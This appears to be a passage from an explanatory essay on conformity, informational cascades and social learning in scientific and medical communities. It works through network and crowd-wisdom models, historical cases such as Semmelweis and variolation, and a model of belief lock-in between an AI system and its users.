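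- Anti-conformists choose whichever reading takes it further away.

Suppose a conformist is 80 percent confident that the firm is doing well, and the average investor is 70 percent confident. Good news would raise her confidence to 86 percent if she treated it as 60 percent reliable, or to 97 percent if she treated it as 90 percent reliable. She treats it as 60 percent reliable because 86 is closer to the average of 70. Bad news would lower her confidence to 73 percent at the lower reliability or 31 percent at the higher, and she again chooses the lower. The average affects how strongly she reacts, but good news still makes her more confident and bad news less so. She therefore keeps using her private evidence, unlike a majority-follower or someone in an informational cascade.

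In simulations with 500 investors, conformists became the largest group, at 38 to 43 percent of the population, although new investors were equally likely to be of any type. All the other types survived in smaller numbers.

Innocenti and Rozzi explain the advantage by splitting an investor's average squared error into two parts:

expected error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far an investor's belief is from the truth on average, and variance measures how much it fluctuates. Suppose a firm does well 70 percent of the time and an investor's belief is equally likely to be 60 or 100 percent. Her bias is 10 points and her variance is 400, so her expected squared error is 10² + 400 = 500. If she moved halfway to a population average of 70, her belief would be 65 or 85, and her error would fall to 25 + 100 = 125. If the average were 10 instead, moving halfway would raise her error to 625 + 100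 = 725. Moving toward the average always reduces the fluctuations, but it reduces the total error only if the average is reasonably accurate.

Selection keeps the average belief accurate, because the investors with the worst beliefs tend to leave. In the main simulations, new investors also start with a belief of 50 percent, which stops the average from becoming too extreme. To test whether selection alone was enough, Innocenti and Rozzi had newcomers adopt the average belief when they arrived. Conformists were still the largest group, at 35 to 46 percent of the population, although their share varied much more between simulations.

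However, the conformists succeed partly because all the investors make a mistake. The firm's performance can change in every period, but investors add up the news as if performance never changed. Even a standard investor therefore becomes nearly certain that the firm is doing well, when the right probability might be 70 percent. Staying close to the average protects conformists from this overconfidence.

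If the firm always does well, investors are right to be nearly certain that it will. Innocenti and Rozzi show that conformity is then generally a disadvantage, because new investors keep the average belief below certainty. Conformity still helps investors who have just arrived or have had misleading news. The question of which treatment works better on average is closer to this case, because its answer doesn't change from month to month.

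A hospital also lacks the selection against inaccurate beliefs that makes the average belief trustworthy. Investors who misjudge a firm lose money, but a doctor who prescribes a slightly worse treatment seldom loses her job over it and may never find out. A newcomer would have more reason to follow the average belief in a profession where people with inaccurate beliefs soon have to leave.

### Planck's principle

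The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance through turnover, because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists had been slower to accept the theory of evolution. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) cites their paper and two later ones as tests that gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices.

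The speed of a change can also show whether turnover is enough to explain it. Suppose support for a theory rises from nothing to 75 percent of a field in ten years, while new scientists replace only 30 percent of its members. Even if every newcomer accepts the theory, at least 45 percent of the field must have changed their minds.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that Planck's principle may apply better to ordinary research than to revolutions, because scientists have strong reasons not to ignore a revolutionary theory once it has appeared. They studied what happened after 452 leading life scientists died while still active in research. Using an algorithm that groups papers by topic, they identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

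After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers beforehand, so total output rose by around 5 percent. This increase could be due to chance. The differences appeared only after the deaths and grew over the following years. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, followed a similar pattern.

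The extra papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They came mainly from scientists who had worked in other fields, not from the star's existing competitors. This differs from Planck's account, in which a younger generation adopts the new ideas. March's point about recruitment fits better, because these entrants had not learned the subfield's accepted views from the people who held them.

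Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to deter them. After a star's death, however, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. There was also some evidence that fewer entered subfields whose researchers were tightly connected or shared a narrow set of ideas. In the abstract of an earlier version, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

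The study is strong evidence that losing a dominant scientist changes who works in a subfield, but weaker evidence about conformity, because it measured papers and grants, not beliefs. Outsiders may have stayed away because they accepted the star's views, feared criticism, or expected a better laboratory to beat them to any discovery. Highly cited papers also aren't necessarily correct.

### When newcomers read the same literature

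New scientists usually learn what a field believes by reading its papers. If those papers give a misleading picture of the evidence, even a newcomer who wants to judge for herself may adopt the established view.

Many papers stated that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are damaged by beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped the citations among all 242 English-language papers on this belief in PubMed, a database of medical research.

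Greenberg identified three distortions in how the papers used citations. In citation bias, researchers cite papers that support a claim and neglect those that weaken it. In amplification, papers with no new data repeat the claim, which adds to its apparent support. Invention includes citing a paper that proposed a hypothesis as if it had established a fact. The same problems appeared in successful grant applications, where researchers sometimes used the claim to justify their requests for funding.

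Much of the apparent agreement also had a common source. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, four of the most authoritative papers came from the same laboratory, and two of them used the same data without citing each other. A reader could mistake the four papers for independent findings.

Greenberg concludes that such distortions can generate information cascades. He uses the term more broadly than the economic model does, where each person correctly infers what earlier choices reveal. A researcher who repeats a claim from someone else's introduction may not have checked it. Greenberg's study covers only one claim, so it can't show how common the problem is. A claim with unfounded authority may also still be true.

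Replacing the researchers would do little to correct this kind of error. A new entrant who followed the citations would find mostly supportive papers, and if she cited them in her own introduction, the next entrant would find one more supportive paper. She would be more likely to notice the problem if she searched for the original experiments herself, including those the field had stopped citing.

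## Conformity among researchers who share evidence

Selective citation can mislead a newcomer who relies on a field's papers. But even researchers who honestly share all their results can settle on the worse of two treatments, because a treatment that nobody uses produces no new results. They are much more likely to do so if they want to match their colleagues.

### Learning from colleagues' results

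In *Learning from Neighbors*, the economists Bala and Goyal (1996) modelled people who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs. Each person sees her own results and those of her neighbours, the people she is in contact with, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She always picks the option she currently thinks is best, and never tries another just to learn about it. She learns from her neighbours' results but infers nothing from their choices, so informational cascades can't arise.

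In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to scientists. Suppose doctors know that treatment A cures half of patients, and that a new treatment, B, cures either 55 or 45 percent. A doctor who is 60 percent confident that B is better gives it to ten patients, and only three recover. The likelihood ratio for B being better rather than worse is (0.55/0.45)³ × (0.45/0.55)⁷, or about 0.45, so her confidence falls to 40 percent and she switches to A. Even if B is better, about one doctor in ten would see three or fewer patients recover.

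Her colleagues see the same results and may switch too. If they all do, nobody learns anything more about B, and the department stays with the worse treatment permanently. Zollman found that communities can be more reliable, though slower to learn, when members see fewer of their colleagues' results. In this example, a few doctors who haven't seen the bad results keep using B long enough to find out that it works.

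Seeing fewer colleagues' results helps only on hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) compared groups of six in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups of the same size arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two others' results. Each person ran 1,000 trials per round. When the options succeeded 50 and 51 percent of the time, the ring groups were only about two percentage points more likely to settle on the better one. At 50 and 53 percent, the difference disappeared.

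Bala and Goyal give an example in which a few prominent people mislead an unlimited number of others. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of the better option. Each person sees the results of two neighbours and of five people whom everyone observes, called the Royal Family. If all five have bad luck in the first round, their results outweigh anything a person can see locally, and everyone abandons the better option. If that option succeeds 60 percent of the time, the probability of this is about 1 percent. Without the Royal Family, the society would be certain to learn which option is better.

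*Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) models people who have no desire to conform but end up behaving alike. It shows that if everyone is at least indirectly connected and the options have different payoffs, everyone eventually chooses the same one.

### Adding a reward for conformity

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, added a wish to match one's neighbours. In their model, a doctor's expected payoff from using treatment A is

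k(a − b) + α/(α + β)

Here *a* is the number of neighbours who used A in the last round, *b* is the number who used B, and *k* is the strength of her wish to match them. The fraction is her estimate of A's success rate. If α is 3 and β is 2, she estimates 60 percent, as if she had seen three of five patients recover. She adds each new success to α and each failure to β, and keeps a separate pair of numbers for B.

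For B, the first term is k(b − a). She therefore uses A when

2k(a − b) > (her estimate for B) − (her estimate for A)

Suppose she works in a department of ten where everyone sees everyone's results, and her nine colleagues all use A. The left side is then 18*k*. If *k* is 0.0005, the left side is 0.009, so she will use B if she thinks its success rate is at least one percentage point higher. If *k* is 0.1, the left side is 1.8. Success rates can't differ by more than 1, so she will never use B, however sure she is that it works better. If B's true advantage is five percentage points, any *k* above about 0.003 is enough to keep all ten doctors on A, even if they all know about that advantage.

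Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten in randomly generated networks. A succeeded 50 percent of the time and B 55 percent, and each person ran five trials per round. At *k* = 0.0005, the whole group ended up using B in 96 percent of runs, the same as with no wish to conform. At *k* = 0.1, the whole group ended up using B in 55 percent of runs and A in 44 percent, and remained divided in 1 percent.

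Behaviour also became a poor guide to belief. At *k* = 0.1, everyone acted alike in 99 percent of runs, but everyone agreed about which option was better in only about 16 percent. In most runs, some people were using an option they privately thought was worse. These people respond to what their neighbours do and never consider what their neighbours think, so this doesn't require pluralistic ignorance.

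People start with random beliefs, so the first round's choices are about as likely to favour A as B. If everyone then cares mostly about matching, the group settles on whichever option happens to get ahead. Such a group would be right half the time by luck, which explains the fall to 55 percent.

To check this, Weatherall and O'Connor added more options, only one of which was better than the rest. When researchers had a strong wish to match their colleagues (*k* = 0.5), groups reached the best option in 34 percent of runs with three options, 25 percent with four and 19 percent with five. Choosing at random would give 33, 25 and 20 percent, so conformity had made their shared evidence almost useless. Without conformity, groups with five options found the best one more than 88 percent of the time.

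Conformity did less damage when the better option had a larger advantage. People then received fewer misleading results, and more of them were willing to break with their neighbours.

### Semmelweis and variolation

Weatherall and O'Connor illustrate the model with two episodes from medical history. In 1846, the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis joined the first obstetrical clinic of the Vienna General Hospital, where student doctors delivered babies. About 10 percent of the women there died of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 percent at the neighbouring clinic, where trainee midwives worked. After a colleague cut himself during an autopsy and died of a similar illness, Semmelweis suspected that the students were carrying "cadaverous particles" to their patients. He made them wash their hands, and deaths fell sharply. He published the results, but other doctors rejected the practice.

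The second episode concerns variolation, which involves putting pus from a smallpox sore into a small scratch. The person usually has a mild illness and is then immune. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, saw the practice in Turkey in the early 1700s and had her son variolated there. English physicians resisted it when she returned. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen her son's procedure and knew that it worked, but he hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues. In 1722, Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated, and the practice then spread quickly among the nobility.

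Maitland resembles the people in the simulations who know which option is better but don't use it. The two cases also differ in who a mistake would harm. Doctors who didn't wash their hands were in no danger themselves, whereas Caroline's family faced a smallpox outbreak in London. In the model, a larger personal stake has the same effect as a larger difference between the treatments.

However, Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that nobody can know whether conformity was the cause. Semmelweis's explanation conflicted with the theories of disease accepted at the time, so doctors may have been too sceptical for his figures to persuade them. They may also have thought him a quack and distrusted his data. In either case, each doctor could have rejected handwashing without caring what the others did. The English physicians were similarly suspicious of a treatment that a woman had learned from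 women in a non-Christian country.

### Rings, wheels and cliques

The effect of conformity depends heavily on who is connected to whom. At *k* = 0.1, Weatherall and O'Connor's groups of ten reached the better option in 87 percent of runs when they formed a ring (a "cycle"). They did so in only 57 percent of runs when they formed a wheel, where nine people form a ring and the tenth is connected to all of them.

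If part of a ring uses A and the rest uses B, a doctor on the border has one neighbour using each treatment. For her, a − b is zero, so she is free to act on her beliefs. She also sees results for both treatments, so she eventually learns that B is better and chooses it. The next doctor then has one neighbour using each treatment, and B can spread around the ring one doctor at a time.

In the wheel, the doctor on the border has a third neighbour at the hub. If the hub uses A, the pressure towards A is 2k, or 0.2. She will choose B only if she thinks its success rate is more than 20 points higher, although the true difference is five points. The hub has nine neighbours, so one side is always ahead and the hub is always under pressure to join it. The most influential person in the group is therefore under the most pressure to conform. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that Princess Caroline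 was different because her position gave her great influence but little need to imitate anyone.

Cliques allow two treatments to coexist. Suppose two groups of five doctors are connected by only one pair, and everyone sees all the results within their own group. One group uses A and the other uses B. The A group's connected doctor sees that B works better, but four of her neighbours use A and only one uses B. The pressure on her to use A is 6*k*, so even a *k* of 0.01 would outweigh a true advantage of five points. She therefore keeps using A, and the other four members of her group never see any results for B.

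Once *k* was large enough, 25 to 50 percent of simulation runs on networks like this ended with the groups divided. A whole clique can also know that B is better and still use A, if each member has some contact with people who use B but more with the rest of the clique.

*Conformism and diversity under social learning* (Goyal and Bala, 1998) had already shown that two technologies can coexist when people interact more within their own groups than with outsiders. But its framework has no reward for matching others, so connected groups can make different choices permanently only if the options are equally good. When people also want to conform, one clique can keep using a worse treatment that its neighbours have abandoned.

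### When following the majority helps

In *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, Zollman (2010) found that conformity makes people more reliable in some circumstances. As Weatherall and O'Connor describe his model, each person starts with one piece of private evidence, which is more likely to be right than wrong, and states an opinion based on it. In each later round, people adopt the opinion of most of their neighbours. They never gather more evidence or share the evidence they have.

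Following the majority is then the only way people can benefit from what others know, and it makes them more accurate for the same reason as in the Condorcet jury theorem.

The benefit is smaller if people see only part of the group. Suppose eleven doctors form a ring, and each one counts her own opinion and those of her two neighbours. If two adjacent doctors both start out wrong, each counts at least two wrong opinions out of three, so neither ever changes her mind, even if the other nine are right.

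Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, reach a more optimistic conclusion in a model where people keep receiving new evidence. In each turn, one randomly chosen person receives private evidence and publicly states which of two answers is right. Her payoff from stating an answer is

α × (her confidence in that answer) + (1 − α) × (the share of her neighbours who state it)

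Here α is the weight she gives to honesty, and it differs from person to person. Suppose a doctor's α is 0.6 and all her neighbours say that A is better. Saying B gives her a payoff of 0.6 times her confidence in B, and saying A gives her 0.6 times her confidence in A, plus 0.4. She will say B only if she is more than 83 percent confident in it. With an α below 0.5, she would never say B.

Listeners don't know her α, but they know how honesty varies in the population and what her neighbours have said, so they can take the pressure on her into account. Suppose α is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, listeners start with even odds, and her evidence has the same form as the unbounded signals discussed earlier. The value of her saying B then depends on her neighbours:

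| What her neighbours say | Odds for B after she says B |
|---|---|
| All say A | 4.4 to 1 |
| Evenly divided | 3 to 1 |
| All say B | 1.3 to 1 |

A person who contradicts all her neighbours gives the strongest evidence, but this is rare. When B is the right answer and her neighbours all say A, she says B only 25 percent of the time. On average, people reveal most when their neighbours are evenly divided, because they have no reason to hide what they think.

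In Mohseni and Williams's model, even a statement that agrees with everyone else carries a little information, so learning never stops. They prove that the group will eventually believe and state the truth, whatever the shape of the network. The proof assumes that private evidence can be arbitrarily strong and that some people care almost entirely about honesty. Orzach's community can stop learning for good because everyone in it has the same strong wish to seem average, and no one cares almost entirely about honesty.

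"Eventually" may mean a very long time, so Mohseni and Williams also simulated groups of up to 20 people for 100 turns. Rings, in which everyone has two neighbours, did best, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations. When nearly everyone in a ring agrees, the neighbours of a single dissenter each see one person on either side, which frees them to say what they think. Stars, in which everyone is connected only to one central person, did worst, because people with a single neighbour never see an even split.

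*Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) gives another reason for some optimism. In its model, people average the opinions their neighbours express, which may differ from the neighbours' real opinions. The more a person conforms, the less she influences the group's final opinion. Misstated opinions also need not make the group less accurate.

### Why the models disagree

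The models start from different assumptions about what people know, what they share and how they interpret one another.

| | Weatherall and O'Connor | Zollman (2010) | Mohseni and Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions at the start | Random | More often right than wrong | Shared, and revised as people speak |
| What people share | Results | Opinions | Opinions |
| How they interpret conformists | They expect neighbours to repeat their last choice | They take opinions at face value | They allow for the pressure to conform |
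| Source of new evidence | Only the options people use | None | Private evidence, whatever people say |
| Effect of conformity | Usually harmful | Often helpful | Slows learning but doesn't prevent it |

The results of the first two models are compatible. If ten doctors who are each right 60 percent of the time all follow the initial majority, with a coin toss to break ties, they will settle on the better treatment about 73 percent of the time. That is better than 60 percent, but well below the 96 percent that Weatherall and O'Connor's groups achieved by sharing results with little or no conformity. Following the majority can be a good substitute for seeing colleagues' evidence, but it adds little once people can see that evidence. If the initial opinions are random, as they might be about a completely new treatment, the majority is right only half the time.

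A little imitation can save time even when researchers share their results. Weatherall and O'Connor found that it sometimes helped researchers in ring networks reach the better option in at least 25 percent fewer rounds, with little loss of accuracy. A doctor may switch to B because a neighbour has, before she has seen enough results to be convinced.

The difference from Mohseni and Williams probably has more to do with where evidence comes from. In their model, a person who says A for the sake of harmony still receives evidence about B, as does the next person, whereas in Weatherall and O'Connor's, a group that uses only A produces no results for B. To test how much this matters, Weatherall and O'Connor ran a version in which people occasionally ignored their neighbours and used the option they believed was better. If this happened often enough, groups became increasingly likely to form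 accurate beliefs. Conformity remained harmful in most networks. But when everyone was connected to everyone else, a strong wish to conform could help, because it slowed agreement and some people kept trying a minority option.

A hospital department has features of all these models. Its doctors can read trials of B from elsewhere while prescribing A, so they keep getting new evidence. But they mostly see what their colleagues prescribe rather than their reasons for it, and a newcomer can't easily tell how much pressure her colleagues were under when they chose. If only one hospital performs a procedure, new evidence may depend entirely on whether its doctors are willing to try something else.

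### Whose majority to believe

Scientists often have to rely on people in other fields whose data they can't assess. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, asked which rules for believing others lead to the truth in this situation. Each researcher in his model studies one pill. She shares data with neighbours who study the same pill, and her method eventually gives her the right answer. She can ask her neighbours only whether they think each of the other pills works.

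Mayo-Wilson proved that a whole community eventually believes the truth if everyone adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour and nobody misunderstands anyone. The community may not all reach the truth if people instead adopt the opinion held by most of their neighbours.

For example, suppose four researchers are all connected to each other and wrongly believe that a pill works. One of them also knows an expert on that pill, who says it doesn't. If she goes by the majority, the other three researchers outweigh the expert, and all four keep their false belief forever. If she copies a random neighbour, she has a one in four chance of adopting the expert's view each time, and the others may then copy it from her. Since the expert never adopts the false belief, all four eventually come to believe the truth.

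Following the majority of neighbours still leads to the truth if people poll only those with the shortest chain of contacts to an expert. This rule also had the lowest error rate in simulations where people sometimes misheard each other. Copying a random neighbour had the highest, perhaps because a single misunderstanding is enough to change the copier's mind. A newcomer would therefore do better to ask several colleagues who work on the question, or who know people who do, than to poll everyone in the department.

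Mayo-Wilson also found that when researchers mostly talked to others in their own field, they discovered the truth sooner because they shared more data. But people outside the field then made more mistakes, because news usually had to pass through more intermediaries to reach them.

### When people and an AI system learn from each other

In the network models, people can tell which colleague a result came from, but an intermediary that combines many people's opinions can hide where the evidence came from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI system that learns from its users' beliefs while the users learn from the system.

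A group of N − 1 people and one AI system are trying to estimate an unknown number. The people keep making independent measurements, which are noisy but right on average. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's stated belief, and the AI combines the beliefs of all the people. Everyone states an estimate and its precision, which is the reciprocal of its variance and indicates how much evidence seems to support it. The AI multiplies each person's stated precision by λ₁, which represents how much it trusts people, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂, which represents how much people trust the AI.

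People mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent of their own. Suppose there are 100 people, each with one unit of evidence, and both trust values are 0.11. The AI counts 0.11 units from each person, or 11 in total. Each person then counts 0.11 of those 11 units, or 1.21, as evidence from the AI. This is more than the one unit she supplied, although nobody has measured anything new. The next round trip turns 1.21 units into 1.46, and so on.

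Each round trip multiplies the evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the threshold is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, recycled evidence shrinks with each trip. If both trust values were 0.09, one unit would come back as 0.81. People would be overconfident, but new measurements would eventually bring them to the truth. Above the threshold, recycled evidence grows exponentially, while real evidence grows by the same amount each round. Later measurements then have less and less influence, and the group becomes certain of a value that is permanently affected by early errors. With 100 people, recycled evidence grows this way when both trust values exceed 0.1.

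Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the estimate has no chance of settling on exactly the right value, but it may settle very close. In the example with trust values of 0.11, the final estimate is about as accurate as the average of more than a thousand independent measurements. Even with trust values of 0.5, it is as accurate as the average of more than a hundred. A bias shared by early measurements, or a later change in the facts, is a greater danger because the group is by then too confident to respond to new evidence.

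The theorem also covers groups without an AI system. If thirteen doctors all share their beliefs with one another and each gives her colleagues' stated precision a weight of λ, the threshold is 12λ = 1. A weight of just over 8 percent would be enough to lock in an error if the doctors never allowed for their influence on each other. This is a circular form of redundancy neglect, in which people count their own evidence again when it comes back to them through others.

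Real groups may stay below the threshold, since people tend to give each opinion less weight when the crowd is larger. Qiu and colleagues also point out that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions, could move beliefs back towards the truth.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models the AI's influence differently. People repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of their neighbours and the output of an AI system. That output is itself an average of people's current beliefs and the system's past output. Averaging can't take the group beyond the range of its members' initial beliefs, but the AI can change whose beliefs count most. A system trained mainly on one subgroup's opinions would therefore draw everyone towards that subgroup.

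Evidence that such loops affect real users is limited. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT and measured the variety of users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety tended to decline faster after a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues consider this early evidence because something else may have changed at the same time. The decline also doesn't show that users adopted false beliefs, because a group's views also become less varied as it learns the truth.

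## Ways to limit lock-in and what they cost

A new doctor who follows her department's majority may be doing the best she can for her patients, but her choice hides evidence her colleagues may need. Getting people to reveal such evidence usually requires someone to give something up.

In the cascade model, when each doctor's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time, doctors who choose late are right about 84 percent of the time. If the first eleven doctors agreed to follow their own evidence, and everyone after them adopted the majority view of those eleven, the later doctors would be right 92 percent of the time. However, the first eleven would make an average of 3.3 wrong choices in total, compared with 2.2 in the ordinary model. The department would have fewer wrong choices overall only after about fifteen more doctors had chosen, and the patients affected by the extra early mistakes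 would not be the ones who benefited.

### When good reasoners form a bad group

*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) examines the claim that a group can be irrational even if its members are rational, and vice versa. In its model, as in Bala and Goyal's, people repeatedly choose between options and see their own and their neighbours' results. A method counts as good if its probability of choosing the best option approaches one as results accumulate.

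A doctor might usually prescribe whichever treatment has worked best so far but occasionally pick one at random. If she picks at random with probability 1/n for her *n*th patient, she will average about 7 random picks in her first thousand patients and 14 in her first million. The number grows without limit, so she eventually finds the better treatment.

Suppose a doctor experiments less when she can see other doctors' results, because she has more evidence to go on. She picks a treatment at random for her *n*th patient with probability 1/n^k, where *k* is the number of doctors whose results she sees, including herself. When *k* is 2, her expected number of random picks never exceeds 1.65, however many patients she treats. Two such doctors can therefore both abandon the better treatment after a few bad results and never return to it, although either would have found it alone.

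Doctors who might not find the best treatment alone can find it as a group. Suppose each doctor has a favourite, which she prescribes to her nth patient with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses whatever has worked best so far. On her own, a doctor whose favourite is A may never try B if A works on her first patient. But a connected group of such doctors will find the best treatment as long as every treatment is somebody's favourite, because the doctor who favours B keeps trying it and her colleagues learn from the results.

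Individual and group rationality agree under some definitions. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if each member's method would lead her to the best option whatever her neighbours did, the whole group finds it too. All these results concern the long run, so they don't show how much a real department would gain or lose in ten years.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt that irrational members are often the reason real groups succeed. They suggest treating informational cascades as a problem of cooperation. A doctor who follows her own evidence after a cascade has started may be rational if she accepts a greater risk of error so that others can learn from her.

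### Reporting one's own judgement separately

A doctor can avoid much of this conflict by reporting what her own evidence favours, even when she acts on the combined evidence. In the original example, she had evidence of 2 to 1 for B, and her colleagues' majority was worth 4 to 1 for A. She could prescribe A and tell the department that the trials alone would have led her to B, at odds of 2 to 1. If two more newcomers have independent evidence of the same strength for B and do the same, the three reports together favour B by 8 to 1. This outweighs the majority, so the third newcomer should prescribe B.

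She has to report the judgement she formed before considering her colleagues' opinions. If she gave only her final figure, a 33 percent chance that B is better, the next doctor might combine it with the majority view and count that view twice.

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, have argued online about how far people should defer to others. Critics of deference point out that people who defer adopt an opinion without the reasons behind it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. People who expect to defer also have less reason to look for evidence. Others reply that nobody can investigate everything, so most deference is appropriate. One suggestion is to defer by default where thousands of experts are nearly certain, and to examine the arguments where a few experts are unsure.

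Some people go further and defend epistemic modesty, the view that a person should give her own opinion no special weight just because it is hers. They can appeal to a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. It shows that two people cannot knowingly disagree about how probable something is if they start from the same prior probabilities, both follow Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of both facts. But real colleagues rarely know that they started from the same priors, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that either is irrational.

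Opponents of modesty also argue that blended probabilities lead to bad decisions. Suppose a doctor thinks a new procedure has an 80 percent chance of working and, if it works, would save each patient ten days in hospital. Her colleagues think it has a 20 percent chance and would save two days. Averaging the probabilities and the benefits separately gives a 50 percent chance of saving six days, or an expected saving of three days. But the doctor expects to save eight days and her colleagues expect to save 0.4, which average 4.2. This is a good reason not to average probabilities and benefits separately, but not a reason to ignore the colleagues, since the second calculation weights both views equally.

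Another argument from this debate, more useful to new entrants, concerns how a group came to hold an unusual opinion. If members joined with ordinary views and changed their minds after doing research, their agreement reflects evidence that outsiders may lack, but it adds much less if they joined because they already held the opinion. A doctor new to a department could therefore ask her colleagues what they prescribed before they joined.

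A newcomer may find it uncomfortable to report a separate judgement, because she has to tell her colleagues that she doubts the treatment they all use. She may also judge carelessly, since no patient's care depends on her judgement. And her report can't replace results from patients, which the department gets only if someone prescribes B.

### Collecting judgements before showing the tally

A department could also ask everyone for a judgement before anyone sees the others' answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied how seeing others' answers affects a group's estimates. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate ones. Between estimates they saw either nothing, the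 group's average or everyone's answers.

Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates, but the group's accuracy did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, which made the group a worse guide for an outsider. Yet these students became more confident than those who saw no one else's answers.

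A simple identity helps to explain this result:

squared error of the average = average squared individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose four doctors estimate how many patients in a thousand will have a side effect, and the true number is 100. They then see one another's estimates, and each moves their own halfway towards the average.

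| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 90, 110, 130, 150 | 105, 115, 125, 135 |
| Average estimate | 120 | 120 |
| Average squared individual error | 900 | 525 |
| Diversity | 500 | 125 |
| Squared error of the average | 400 | 400 |

The typical doctor is now closer to the truth, but the group's average is no better, and the true number is no longer within the range of the group's answers. Individual accuracy must have improved in Zurich too, since diversity fell and the error of the average didn't rise. Farrell confirmed this in a 2011 reanalysis of the data. Seeing the others' answers therefore helped the students but left anyone who later consulted the group with less information and more misplaced confidence.

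Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the group's average could improve as well. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network (everyone had the same number of contacts), a centralised network (one person had far more influence than the rest) or a control group with no contacts. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn study wisdom of crowds can prevail*, participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. They could revise their answers twice and earned up to $10 depending on how accurate their final answer was.

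The average estimate became more accurate in decentralised networks. In centralised networks, it moved towards the central person's estimate and was about as likely to get worse as better.

The explanation depends on how much people trust themselves. In the model that Becker and colleagues used, a person's new estimate is

w × her own estimate + (1 − w) × the average of her contacts' estimates

If everyone in a decentralised network gives their own estimate the same weight, *w*, the group's average stays where it started. But the more accurate participants tended to have a higher *w*, so the others moved towards them. Suppose the true number is 100, and one doctor estimates 105 and another 145. If the first gives her own estimate a weight of 80 percent and the second gives hers 40 percent, they move to 113 and 121. Their average improves from 125 to 117.

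The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments differed, because the Zurich students were also in a decentralised network when they saw everyone's answers. Becker and colleagues argue from simulations that the earlier experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Lorenz and colleagues did observe a slight fall in the group's error, mainly when students saw the average, which they attribute to the questions. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the displayed average far above the truth, so students who moved up towards the average often moved closer to the truth. On the murder question, for example, the average first guess was 838 and the median was 170, while the right answer was 198.

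The improvement in decentralised networks may not be universal either. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals became more accurate but the group average did not measurably change.

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes centralisation as the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of social influence can't be predicted from network structure alone, because it also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. A meeting without a chair may still be centralised in practice, since *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that open discussion affects estimates in much the same way as a centralised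 network.

### Why estimates and votes can diverge

Better estimates don't guarantee better choices, for example when a doctor has to choose a treatment. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) shows that when people choose between two options, social influence usually enlarges the initial majority, whether or not it is right. Sharing numerical estimates first doesn't reliably prevent this.

For example, suppose a department will adopt B if it cures more than 60 percent of patients, and the true figure is 61. Five doctors estimate 40, 50, 55, 61 and 64 percent, so two would vote for B. After seeing one another's estimates, they revise them to 54, 56, 57, 59 and 59. The average has moved closer to the true figure, from 54 to 57, but now nobody would vote for B. The department would have done better to keep a record of the first estimates, which showed that two doctors had reason to support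 B.

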